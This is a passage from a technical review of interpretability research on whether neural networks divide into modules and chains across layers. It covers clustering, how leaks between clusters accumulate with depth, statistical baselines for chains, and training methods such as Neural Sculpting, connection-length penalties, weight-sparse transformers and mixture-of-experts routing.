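Shilov and colleagues ran the most direct test, because they grouped units that were important together over ten million prompts. Their algorithm puts each unit in only one group, which they acknowledge can separate units that work together. To reduce the problem, they ran it at six levels of detail and pooled the results, so a unit could appear in different groups at different levels. This nearly doubled the share of prompts that their groups could partly explain, from 5.7% for the best single level to 10.3%. Some of the gain could come from having groups of more sizes, but we would also expect a gain if units belong to more than one group. A random baseline reached 3%, so small reusable groups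 exist. The low coverage doesn't show that the remaining prompts use shared units, because the method could also have missed groups for other reasons.

### What separation would cost

Golechha and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that separate clusters have much less room for features, which is one reason they might be rare. They regard this as an advantage because a network with fewer features should be easier to interpret, but it also means that keeping clusters apart during training may require a tradeoff.

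The reasoning depends on how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a space. If we allow a fixed amount of overlap, the number grows exponentially with the number of units, n, roughly as e^(cn), where c depends on the overlap. Now divide the units into k equal clusters and seal them, so that no feature uses units from more than one. Each cluster has room for e^(cn/k) features, for a total of

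k × e^(cn/k).

Suppose 1,000 units have room for a trillion features. Two sealed clusters of 500 would have room for a million each, or two million in total. Four clusters of 250 would have room for only 4,000 in total. The loss is smaller but still large when features are on pairs of units, as in the example. A layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, while ten sealed clusters of ten have only 450.

A network may not be able to use all of these directions. Features in superposition interfere with each other when they are active together, and a network has to compute with them as well as store them. A network with a simple task may also need far fewer features than it has room for, so sealing its clusters might do no harm. Shilov and colleagues speculate that dedicated groups are worthwhile mainly for common computations that need precise answers, such as grammatical agreement or closing a parenthesis,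 because a dedicated group would reduce interference from other functions. They haven't tested this, and they point out that common behaviours are also easier for their method to find.

If superposition does shape how units are shared, it should affect some tasks more than others. The four-unit network fails when two overlapping features are active together, so training should favour sharing units between features that rarely occur together. Tax law and football seldom come up in the same sentence, and a language model could store both in the same units with little interference. In the two-digit network, both columns are always in use. If they shared units, their features would constantly interfere, which is a reason to keep the columns apart. Superposition is therefore a plausible reason why language models don't divide neatly by topic, but a poor explanation for missing columns in a small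 network that always does both halves of its task at once.

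## Why is a pathway harder to follow the deeper the network?

Extra layers make a pathway harder to follow for three reasons. The number of routes through the network multiplies with every layer, so there are more candidate chains to search. A small leak between pathways at each layer builds up until they mix. And with so many candidates, some will look strong by chance. The search is the easiest of these problems to deal with.

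### Counting the routes

In a fully connected network, a route from input to output passes through one unit in every hidden layer. The number of routes is therefore the number of inputs, times the width of each hidden layer, times the number of outputs. For the digit perceptrons of Filan and colleagues, which have four hidden layers of 256 units, this is

784 × 256⁴ × 10 ≈ 34 trillion.

One more hidden layer of the same width would multiply the total by 256. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, counted the routes in several networks that take small CIFAR-10 photographs as input:

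| Network | Hidden units (or channels) | Routes from a pixel to an output |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, three hidden layers of 500 | 1,500 | 3.8 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-18 | 4,800 | 2.2 × 10⁵³ |
| VGG-16 | 12,416 | 5.9 × 10⁵⁴ |
| ResNet-50 | 26,560 | 2.6 × 10¹³⁶ |

Grouping units into clusters leaves far fewer routes, but the number still grows exponentially with depth. With k clusters in each of L layers, there are kᴸ routes that pass through one cluster per layer. At four clusters per layer, a 12-layer network has 16.8 million routes and a 24-layer network has 281 trillion.

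### Why the count alone doesn't prevent a search

We can add up the strengths of all the routes from an input to an output without listing them. A route's strength is the product of the absolute weights along it. If we put the absolute weights of each layer in a matrix and multiply the matrices together, each entry of the result is the total strength of the routes from one input to one output. The calculation is quick because it adds up the routes that meet at a unit and carries only their total forward.

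Lebeurrier and colleagues used the same shortcut to count routes. They set every weight to 1, so every route had a strength of 1, and ran the network once. For the digit perceptrons, this run takes about 400,000 multiplications, one per weight, and counts all 34 trillion routes.

Finding the strongest chain of clusters is also easy if a chain's strength is the product of the strengths of its links. For the 12 layers with four clusters each, a method called dynamic programming first records the strongest link from the first layer to each cluster in the second. For each cluster in the third layer, it extends the four recorded chains to that cluster and keeps only the strongest result. It repeats this for each later layer. The method compares 16 extensions at each of 11 steps, so it finds the strongest of the 16.8 million chains after 176 comparisons.

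The "combinatorial explosion" that Golechha and colleagues mention comes from choosing the clusters, a problem that spectral clustering avoids.

The shortcut doesn't work when a chain's strength isn't a product of separate links, as in an ablation test of a whole route. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (*IPE*, 2025) test routes through the attention heads and layers of language models. They remove the first component's contribution from the input of the second, recompute the second's output, pass the change on to the third, and so on up to the prediction. Since they can't do this for every route, they work backwards from the output and extend a partial route only if its effect is above a threshold.

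Brunello and colleagues tested their method on a task in which the model has to work out that John gave an apple to Mary. In GPT-2 small, the method scored 2.24 on a standard benchmark, close to the best score of 2.30 and far above the 0.25 for a random choice. In Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, it scored only 0.35, compared with 0.28 for a random choice and 1.63 for the best method, which scores connections separately. They suspect that their search covered too little of the larger set of routes.

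A search like this can also discard strong routes. The effect of a partial route combines the effects of all the complete routes that contain it, so two strong routes with opposite effects can cancel out and make the partial route look unimportant. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a similar search that keeps only the strongest partial routes at each step, so it can lose a route that looks weak at one point.

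Adding up all the routes avoids this risk but doesn't identify a chain. If an early group strongly affects a late one, the total is the same whether the effect goes through one group in the middle or is spread over all of them.

### How a small leak builds up

Suppose every layer has two clusters of equal size, left and right, and a share p of the weight leaving each cluster goes to the cluster on the same side of the next layer. If we start on the left, the share still on the left after one step is p. After two steps, it is the share that stayed both times plus the share that crossed over and came back, or p² + (1 − p)². With p at 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. After m steps, it is

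(1 + (2p − 1)ᵐ) / 2.

| Share kept at each step | After 1 step | After 4 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

With two clusters, a value of 0.5 means the division is gone. The convolutional network of Golechha and colleagues kept about 0.6 of its squared weight inside two clusters. If every layer did the same, and the clusters lined up perfectly from layer to layer, the columns they formed would be indistinguishable after four steps. Even clusters that kept 0.9 of their weight, which would look very clear in any one layer, would be almost fully mixed after ten steps.

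For k clusters, the share that ends up in the right one is

1/k + (1 − 1/k) × ((kp − 1)/(k − 1))ᵐ.

For example, if each of four clusters keeps half of its weight at each step, that is twice the share expected by chance. After four steps, only 26% of the weight is in the right cluster, compared with 25% by chance.

*Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling* (2019) gives every route a probability by dividing its strength by the total strength of all routes. Under the assumptions here, the share in the formulas above is the chance that a route drawn with these probabilities ends in the cluster where it would belong if it had never leaked.

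The formulas assume that the clusters have equal sizes, that p is the same at every step, and that the weight that leaves a cluster spreads evenly over the others. They also ignore signs and assume even mixing inside each cluster, so that where a route enters has no effect on where it goes next. Real networks may not mix this evenly. If all the weight that leaves a cluster came from a few units with little connection to the cluster's other units, those other units could carry a signal through many layers with almost no loss.

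The formulas overstate how much weight stays on the pathway, because they include weight that crosses to the other side and comes back, even though it has passed through the wrong modules on the way. The share that never leaves in m steps is pᵐ. For p = 0.9, this is 66% after four steps and 35% after ten.

How hard a pathway is to follow depends on its number of steps, which can be much smaller than the number of layers when there are skip connections. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced routes between the features of transcoders in an 18-layer language model. The routes from the input words to the prediction averaged 3.7 steps, or 2.3 with transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. A 10% leak does much less harm over routes this short.

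Long chains are also harder to trace because the transcoders may miss a step. Ameisen and colleagues note that one missing feature can make it impossible to follow a chain any further back. If a method had a 90% chance of capturing each step, independently of the others, it would capture a whole ten-step chain about 35% of the time.

### A task with two independent halves

Patil and colleagues measured the total strength of the routes between each input and each output to look for separate halves in their four-input task. They trained nine perceptrons, with one, two or three hidden layers of 24, 36 or 48 units, until each gave the right outputs for all 16 combinations of inputs. A network passed if, for both pairs of inputs, the totals between the two halves were significantly smaller than the totals within them. All three networks with one hidden layer passed. None of the six deeper networks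 did, though they showed the separation after pruning.

However, the same pattern would appear if every layer leaked the same share of its weight. Suppose every layer of every network kept 70% of its weight on the correct side. A network with one hidden layer has two steps, so its totals would be 38% larger within the halves than between them. The difference would fall to 14% with two hidden layers and 5% with three, even though each layer would be just as divided.

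The test is also weak. Each comparison is between two sets of four values, so it could easily miss a difference of 5%. Finding no difference therefore doesn't show that the two halves are equally connected.

### Whether absolute weights exaggerate the mixing

Another result from Patil and colleagues suggests that much of the strength in these sums has little to do with the task. They trained networks on a task with four inputs and 16 outputs, which a network with hidden layers of only three and two units could learn well. In wider networks, it took nearly every hidden unit to account for 90% of the routes' total strength. The extra width had added many strong routes that the task didn't require.

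Absolute sums also ignore cancelling between routes with opposite signs. When the signs are random and every unit is on, the typical size of the combined effect is the square root of the sum of the routes' squared strengths. Squaring favours large weights, so by this measure, columns with large weights inside them and small ones between them are much easier to follow with depth.

For example, a network might have two columns with one unit each per layer, and weights of size 0.9 within the columns and 0.1 between them. After ten steps, the original column has 55% of the absolute strength but 89% of the squared strength. With random signs, a unit's typical effect on its own column would be nearly three times its effect on the other.

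The two kinds of sum can differ enormously in large networks. In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) calculated both for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The absolute strengths of its routes added up to 1.3 × 10³⁰, while the square root of the sum of their squares was 250. Some gap is inevitable with so many small numbers, but it shows how much could cancel.

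Gonon and colleagues also repeatedly pruned and retrained the network. Each round reduced the absolute sum by a factor of roughly 3 to 10, yet the pruned networks were more accurate than the original for the first 11 rounds. A network evidently doesn't need most of that strength to do the task, although retraining changed the remaining weights, so the pruned networks weren't just smaller copies of the original.

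ReLUs remove many routes too. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) explains that a route is active only if every unit on it is on. If each unit were on for half of the inputs, independently of the others, a route through ten hidden layers would be active for about one input in a thousand. But this would affect routes within and between columns equally, so the mixing would stay the same. ReLUs reduce the mixing only if they switch off routes between columns more often than routes within them.

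Adding up the signed strengths of the active routes instead gives the slope of each output with respect to each input, but it can hide mixing. For example, a network might have to copy x₁ to y₁ and x₂ to y₂, where both inputs are 0 or 1. One hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂ and the other computes x₁ − x₂ + 1. (The 1 keeps the second total from going negative, so the ReLU doesn't change it.) Half the sum of the two units, minus ½, is x₁, and half their difference, plus ½, is x₂.

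The routes from x₁ to y₂ have signed strengths of ½ and −½, so they cancel, as they should. The absolute strengths add up to 1 for all four pairs of input and output, so they show no separation. The signed sums show only that the network gives the right answer. The absolute sums are the better guide here to whether there are columns, because both hidden units depend on both inputs and affect both outputs.

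A fairer test would measure signed effects at the hidden layers as well as from input to output. For each hidden unit, researchers could measure how much it responds to each half of the inputs and how much it affects each half of the outputs. In a network with columns, most units would respond to one half of the inputs and affect the matching half of the outputs. Patil and colleagues didn't report this for their unpruned networks, so their result doesn't distinguish networks without columns from networks whose columns are connected by routes that have little effect.

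Absolute sums seem more useful when the links come from a particular input. Ameisen and colleagues include only the features that are active on one prompt, and base each link on how much one feature contributes to another. They take absolute values, scale the links into each feature so that they add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. The total strength of all routes between every pair of features is then

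A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Over 20 prompts, these totals had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first feature changed the second. So ignoring signs doesn't make the sums useless, at least once the inactive routes are gone.

### How good a chain could look by luck

Even a random network has a strongest chain of clusters. Suppose each layer has four clusters and, by chance, the strongest link out of each cluster carries 28% of its weight instead of 25%. The difference would be hard to notice in any one layer, but following the strongest link for 11 steps gives a chain 1.12¹¹, or about 3.5, times as strong as the average one. And if researchers tested all 4¹² (16.8 million) chains at the usual 5% significance level, about 840,000 would be expected to pass even if none were real.

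The shuffle baseline for the n-cut doesn't deal with this problem, because it tests a whole division of the network rather than the best chain that can be found in it, so a chain needs its own baseline. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed something close to one for circuits, which are sets of connections that supposedly carry out a task. They build random circuits by taking random walks from the model's input to its output until they have enough connections, then check whether the proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of the random circuits.

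Outperforming random circuits proved to be a fairly weak test. One circuit in GPT-2 small helps the model complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year. This circuit outperformed random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections, yet Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the circuit's connections without making it less faithful to the model. They therefore also test individual connections. They add a random route to the circuit, remove one of the connections the route added, and use the resulting change to judge how much an irrelevant connection matters.

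When they test several connections, they divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. Testing every possible chain this way wouldn't be practical. With 16.8 million candidates, the threshold would be about 3 in a billion, and reaching it would take more than 300 million shuffled networks.

Comparing the best chain with the best chains in shuffled networks would take much less computation. Researchers would first fix the clustering method, the number of clusters and the rule for scoring a chain. They would then shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network, find its strongest chain by dynamic programming, and repeat this for, say, 200 copies. If the trained network's best chain scored higher than all 200, the p-value would be 1/201. This would need no further correction for the number of chains, because the search in each shuffled copy covers just as many.

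This would show that the chain is unusually strong, but not that its modules work together. To test that, the researchers could keep the same clusters and change only how they are joined, for example by attaching the first half of one chain to the second half of another. They could then ablate the first module of each chain and measure the effect on the later ones, using inputs that weren't used to choose the chain. If the original chain passed on the effect no better than the rejoined ones, its clusters might still be good modules, but there would be no reason to call them a chain.

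## Can training make modules join up across layers?

Most of the networks described so far were trained only to do a task well, with no reward for dividing into parts. Researchers have also tried to train networks that do divide, either by rewarding separate clusters or by removing connections until little besides the clusters is left. For chains, it matters most whether a method ties a cluster in one layer to a particular cluster in the next. Without such a tie, every layer could have clean clusters that don't line up with those in neighbouring layers.

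### Penalizing eigenvalues

Filan and colleagues added small eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian to the training loss. These eigenvalues set a lower limit on the n-cut. The Cheeger inequalities also set an upper limit on the lowest achievable n-cut, so if the kth eigenvalue is small, some division into k clusters must have a fairly low n-cut.

To use this in training, they need to know how each weight affects an eigenvalue. Take an eigenvector f with eigenvalue λ, scaled so that Σ dᵢfᵢ² = 1. Adding a little weight to the edge between units i and j changes λ by that amount times

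(fᵢ − fⱼ)² − λ(fᵢ² + fⱼ²).

If the two units have the same number in the eigenvector, this is negative, so training strengthens their edge. If they have opposite numbers, it is positive, so training weakens the edge. The penalty therefore reinforces whatever division is already in the eigenvectors.

Filan and colleagues tested this on small perceptrons with three hidden layers of 64 units, trained on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. They penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. Each row averages ten networks, again with 12 clusters:

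| Penalty? | Pruned? | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

In the pruned networks, the penalty lowered the average leak from 59% to 46% and widened the gap between the networks and their shuffled versions. Before pruning, the shuffled versions had a lower n-cut than the penalized networks, so the lower n-cut there probably came from the mix of weight sizes rather than from how training arranged the weights. The pruned networks' error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, though Filan and colleagues say that little accuracy is lost.

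The penalty covers the whole graph, so it could reward columns, but it could also reward the blocks of neighbouring layers that the n-cut tends to favour. Cutting by depth alone can't lower all the penalized eigenvalues, though. In a graph with five layers of units, counting the input and output, only one eigenvector that changes purely with depth has an eigenvalue between 0 and 1. To lower the other two penalized eigenvalues, training has to separate units within layers. Those groups could still be just two layers deep, because the penalty doesn't tie them to groups further up.

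### Seeding columns before training

Filan and colleagues had more success when they changed only the starting weights. They give every hidden unit one of c tags at random. Then they multiply each weight between units with different tags by β, a number below 1, and each weight between units with the same tag by

1 + (1 − β)(c − 1).

The perceptrons had ten tags and a β of 0.6, so weights between tags shrink to 0.6 times their original size and weights within a tag grow to 4.6 times. The average size stays the same, and training then proceeds as usual.

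This method does tie the layers together, because all the hidden layers use the same ten tags. Units with tag 3 in one layer start out strongly connected to units with tag 3 in the next, so the network begins with ten columns. But only about 46% of the weight stays within a tag at each step. By the mixing formula in the previous section, only about 16% of the weight leaving a tag in the first hidden layer would reach the same tag in the fourth, compared with 10% by chance.

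After training and pruning, the digit perceptrons had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary ones, while the shuffles scored about 9.2 in both cases. The average leak fell from 74% to 48%, and test accuracy barely changed, from 98.4% to 98.3%. In the earlier experiments, no ordinary training method produced a gap nearly this large.

But a low n-cut doesn't mean the columns survived. Filan and colleagues don't report whether the final clusters follow the tags from the first hidden layer to the fourth, or what any cluster does. The tags were also random, and naming a single digit doesn't obviously divide into ten independent parts. Any columns that did survive could easily reflect how the network is wired rather than how it computes.

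Seeding had little effect on convolutional networks. In small ones trained on MNIST and pruned, it lowered the n-cut from 10.46 to 10.15, but the shuffles still scored lower, at 10.00. None of the seeded VGG networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Filan and colleagues used a β of 0.8 for these networks, which puts only 28% of the weight within tags at the start.

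### Rewarding one matrix at a time

For each weight matrix they want to divide, Golechha and colleagues subtract from the training loss a multiple of C, the share of the matrix's squared weight that lies inside clusters. Starting from clusters found by spectral clustering gave no lasting advantage, so training can apparently adapt to almost any grouping. They therefore split the units on each side of the matrix into four equal blocks, keeping the units in their existing order.

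The reward changes the weights. In the language model Pythia-70m, with four clusters, C rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two further passes through the training text. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with all of its components divided.

The clusters' functions changed much less. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but clusters in the ordinary network also specialized by class. When the language model Gemma was trained further on chemistry questions, its clusters didn't specialize by question type, with or without the reward, and the divided model performed worse. The results for GPT-2 are hard to use because the paper's main text and appendix give opposite interpretations of the same counts.

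The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues automatically pruned the CIFAR-10 networks down to the parameters needed for each class, and the ordinary network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average. By their count, the connections that the reward discourages make up only 0.37% of the network, so removing them can't account for the difference.

Golechha and colleagues reward clustering in each matrix separately, but clusters can form deeper modules only if they match from one matrix to the next. The arbitrary blocks they use might happen to match, though. If every matrix uses the same four blocks, the first quarter of a layer's units is both an output cluster of one matrix and an input cluster of the next.

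In a language model, the residual stream could extend this to every layer. Each quarter of the stream's numbers would feed the matching quarter of each layer's units, which would write back to the same quarter of the stream. This would form four columns running the length of the model, connected mainly by attention. Golechha and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and at least some of their tests switched clusters on or off in only one layer. The trained models may already contain these columns, so it would be worth checking for them.

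### Pruning until the parts come apart

Patil and colleagues use a method called Neural Sculpting, which removes everything the network doesn't need instead of rewarding clusters. They assume that connections between independent parts will be among the least needed.

They prune hidden units before individual connections. Each unit gets a score,

|∂L/∂a × a|,

where a is its activation and L is the loss. This estimates how much the loss would change if the unit were off. The researchers remove the lowest-scoring units, retrain the network, and repeat. When the network can no longer match its original accuracy, they go back one round and continue in smaller steps. Once no more units can go, they prune connections the same way, starting with the smallest weights.

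The order of pruning matters when several outputs use the same intermediate results. In one logical task, 16 outputs depend on two intermediate values, which depend on three others. When Patil and colleagues pruned only connections, they usually found the first two values but not the other three. They suspect that early rounds of pruning removed some connections from every unit, leaving none with the dense connections the three values required. Pruning units before connections solved the problem.

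Then they cluster the units in each layer by which units in all later layers they can still reach. They record this for each unit as a list of ones and zeros, and group units with similar lists. The linking rule described at the start then joins clusters in neighbouring layers. The links between layers come from the surviving connections, not from the researchers' choice of groups.

Neural Sculpting produced two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials with pairs of digits. The networks had two to four hidden layers, each starting with up to 1,568 units. This is unusually good evidence for pathways. With no connections left between the modules, the left digit can't influence the answer for the right digit, which rules out small leaks and routes that cancel out.

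A more complicated digit task gave mixed results. The network received images of two digits from 0 to 7, and had to convert each digit to three binary digits and combine these in three different logical functions. Patil and colleagues usually recovered the three output modules and, in deeper networks, the two modules that read the digits. But the layers in between, where the network turns the images into digits and starts combining them, usually stayed together as a single module.

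The method also depends on how the task is built:

- A network with fewer layers than the task has steps tends to merge the later steps into one module.
- Parts are easier to find when more outputs reuse them.
- They are harder to find when they share inputs. With enough overlap, early layers form one module that serves both parts.

A task may have more than one correct chain for a network to learn, because the same logical function can often be broken into steps in several ways. Many of the trials counted as failures found a valid solution with four or six more connections than the intended one.

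The search also takes a lot of computation. For each network and each starting point, Patil and colleagues tried 70 combinations of pruning steps and kept the sparsest result.

### Charging for the length of connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, borrowed an idea from brains, where long connections cost energy and space. They give every unit a position, with each layer in a row, and add a cost for connections:

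loss = prediction error + λ Σ (length × |weight|).

A connection's length includes the sideways distance between its two units and a fixed amount for the step from one row to the next. Without the sideways distance, the penalty would be an ordinary L1 penalty. It also applies to biases. For a given weight, the penalty is smallest when the connection goes straight up, so units that work together in successive layers should gather into columns.

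Moving units by adjusting weights alone is hard, because a unit may have to pass through a worse arrangement to reach a better one. Liu and colleagues therefore pause training at regular intervals and swap two units in a layer whenever this shortens the total length of the connections. Each unit keeps its connections, so a swap doesn't change what the network computes.

The method ties the layers together through position, and the researchers don't have to say how many columns there should be or who belongs to them. In one test, the network received four numbers and had to output

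y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³.

The trained network had two separate parts running from input to output, one for each formula. In another test, the network had to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). One hidden layer had only one active unit, and its activation closely tracked the sum under the square root. That looks like a true chain, in which the network computes an intermediate quantity and then uses it.

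A network trained on modular addition formed three parallel modules. Removing one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but a majority vote among three should usually survive losing one voter. It seems more likely that each module narrows down the answer and the network needs all three to identify it. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights produced a noticeably different network, though it still had a tree of modules.

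The method hurt performance much more on some tasks than on others. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. The error on the two separate formulas rose by about a quarter, but the error on the square root rose about elevenfold, from a very low starting point. All of these networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor in at most two hours, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work on larger ones.

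### Transformers with one weight in a thousand

The most ambitious attempt so far is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

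They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it with every other part fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

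The model closes a string in two steps. In the first layer, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head in layer 10 then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and is an example of a chain that skips many layers through the residual stream.

A circuit for closing nested lists has three steps. The model marks each opening bracket, an attention head in layer 2 averages these marks over the text so far to estimate the nesting depth, and a head in layer 4 checks whether the estimate is high enough for two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make a nested list look flat to the model. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence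 than ablation alone, since the prediction depends on how one step feeds the next.

These chains satisfy most of the requirements set out at the start, but only for one task at a time. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections. In the whole model, which is what a clustering algorithm would be given, these components connect mostly to parts outside their circuits. The method makes individual routes easy to trace, but it does not divide the model into columns.

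Gao and colleagues work without clusters. They limit the number of connections so severely that a person can follow the ones that remain. A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have a meaning of their own, which wasn't the case in the ordinary models it tested.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

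The researchers have begun applying the method to existing models. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This suggests that the two models share that step, though not necessarily the whole chain of steps.

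### Paths through a mixture of experts

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains several groups of units, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The sequence of experts a token passes through is its expert path. If tokens followed a few recurring paths, these models might have something like chains without any special training.

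In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues at Apple (2026) studied a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, which allows about 10²⁹ paths. They recorded only the top expert in each layer, although the model uses four. They conclude that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the possible paths, and that different paths specialize in categories such as punctuation, names or verbs of speech.

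Their counts don't support the idea of a few recurring paths. Under ordinary routing, 7.18 million tokens followed 6.26 million different paths, so at least 74% of the tokens took a path that no other token in the sample took. Any 7 million tokens would use only a tiny fraction of the 10²⁹ possible paths, even if each token took its own, so the small fraction isn't evidence that paths recur.

Gu and colleagues then made the paths more regular by giving each block of four neighbouring layers the same router. The residual stream changes little from one layer to the next, so a shared router tends to make the same choice again, which ties a particular expert in one layer to a particular expert in the next. The average overlap between the experts a token used in consecutive layers rose from 48% to 79%. Average accuracy on eight tests also rose, from 47.5% to 49.6%, and a version with 16 billion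 parameters improved on 10 of 12 tests.

In another experiment, they identified the 500 most common paths early in training and allowed only those from then on. The model scored 48.9%, about the same as the 48.7% for a model with unrestricted routing. With 100 paths it scored 48.2%, and with 10 paths 46.2%. So a language model of this size can manage with a few hundred paths, even though it uses more when routing is unrestricted.

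An expert path shows which experts a token used, but not whether each expert used the previous one's output, so it may not be a chain. One of the robustness tests suggests that it isn't. When Gu and colleagues randomly reassigned the experts in every layer, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 5,328% with ordinary routing but by only 237% with shared routers. Since reassignment did much less harm with shared routers, the experts on different paths are probably less distinct than with ordinary routing.

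Shorter paths recur more often and seem to have clearer meanings. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) followed tokens through layers 8 to 16 of GPT-OSS-20B. They found that individual experts handled unrelated things, but tokens with the same path usually had related meanings, even across languages. For example, "overseas" shared a path with two Chinese words for the same idea.

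To see where this comes from, Ye and colleagues split the residual stream into the part that affects a layer's routing and the part that doesn't. The first part predicted the current layer's expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Each layer therefore sorts tokens on a largely new basis. A path combines nine of these sortings, so two tokens that follow the same path will have a lot in common, whether or not the experts work together.

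Ye and colleagues think the experts work together, with each one preparing the signal for the next router. As evidence, they show that the part of the signal the current router can't read predicts the next layer's expert about 65% to 75% of the time. But that information is in the signal before the current expert acts, so the result is weak evidence that the expert put it there. A better test would be to replace one expert's output and check whether later routers change their choices.

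Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether individual experts are as muddled as this suggests. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives single experts in the model OLMoE quite narrow descriptions, such as legal citations and journal abbreviations, or the middle parts of rare surnames.

### What the successful methods share

The methods differ greatly in how they tie layers together and in how well anyone has checked the result:

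| Method | What ties a group to one in a later layer | Evidence of a pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue penalty | Nothing in particular | Only a lower n-cut |
| Seeded starting weights | The same tags in every hidden layer | Only a lower n-cut |
| Clusterability reward | Perhaps the order of the units | None tested |
| Neural Sculpting | The connections that survive pruning | Two separate modules in 33 of 36 trials |
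| Cost for connection length | Position | Separate parts for separate formulas |
| Weight-sparse transformers | The few connections allowed | Circuits of two or three steps |
| Shared routers | The same router for four layers | Which experts a token used, but not what they passed on |

The three methods with good evidence all remove or shrink most of the connections. That makes sense because leaks build up with depth. Even a 10% leak blurs a pathway after ten steps, while a connection of exactly zero leaks nothing, however many layers follow.

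Sparsity alone isn't enough. Filan and colleagues pruned away 90% of the weights in their digit perceptrons, but about three quarters of the clusters' edge weight still went to other clusters. Liu and colleagues found that an L1 penalty alone gave a sparse network without clear modules, on a task where their full method found two. A suitable task isn't enough either. The deeper networks of Patil and colleagues showed the two halves of the four-input task only after pruning. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a controlled comparison.

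The studies also use similar tasks. Researchers mostly chose digits, formulas and small programming problems because they already knew what the parts should be. This makes the results easy to check, but it has given the methods little chance to find unexpected pathways. The failures in the middle layers of the harder digit task suggest that even a known division becomes difficult once the parts have to interact.

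How well these methods scale to large models is the hardest limit to assess. Only shared routers improved a model with billions of parameters, and they don't show that one expert feeds the next. The methods that do produce traceable pathways have worked only in much smaller networks, or need so much computation that Gao and colleagues don't expect frontier models to be trained this way.

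## Which methods find groups that span many layers, and are they chains?

Several methods find groups that span many layers in ordinary language models, without special training, and some of these groups span a dozen layers. Whereas the weight graph links units with large weights between them, most of these methods link parts of a network that matter on the same inputs. This finds small groups with recognizable functions, but two parts can matter on the same inputs even if neither feeds into the other.

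### A graph of shared credit

Shilov and colleagues ran a very large search of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model ten million passages, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's top choice for the next token. A unit's attribution is the size of

(the unit's activation) × (the slope of the top choice's log probability with respect to that activation).

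A unit's attribution approximates how much the log probability would change if the unit were switched off. If a unit favours the top choice and has an attribution of 0.7, switching it off should roughly halve that choice's probability.

For each passage, the researchers listed the five units with the highest attributions in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 of the 430,080 units. Two units get an edge if they appear on the same lists much more often than chance would predict. If each is listed for 10,000 of the ten million passages, they would share about 10 passages by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3. The edge weight is the number of standard deviations above the chance level. The researchers dropped edges with weights below 8, so these two units would have to share about 35 passages to keep their edge. Without this correction for chance, units that matter for almost every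 passage would have heavy edges to almost every other unit.

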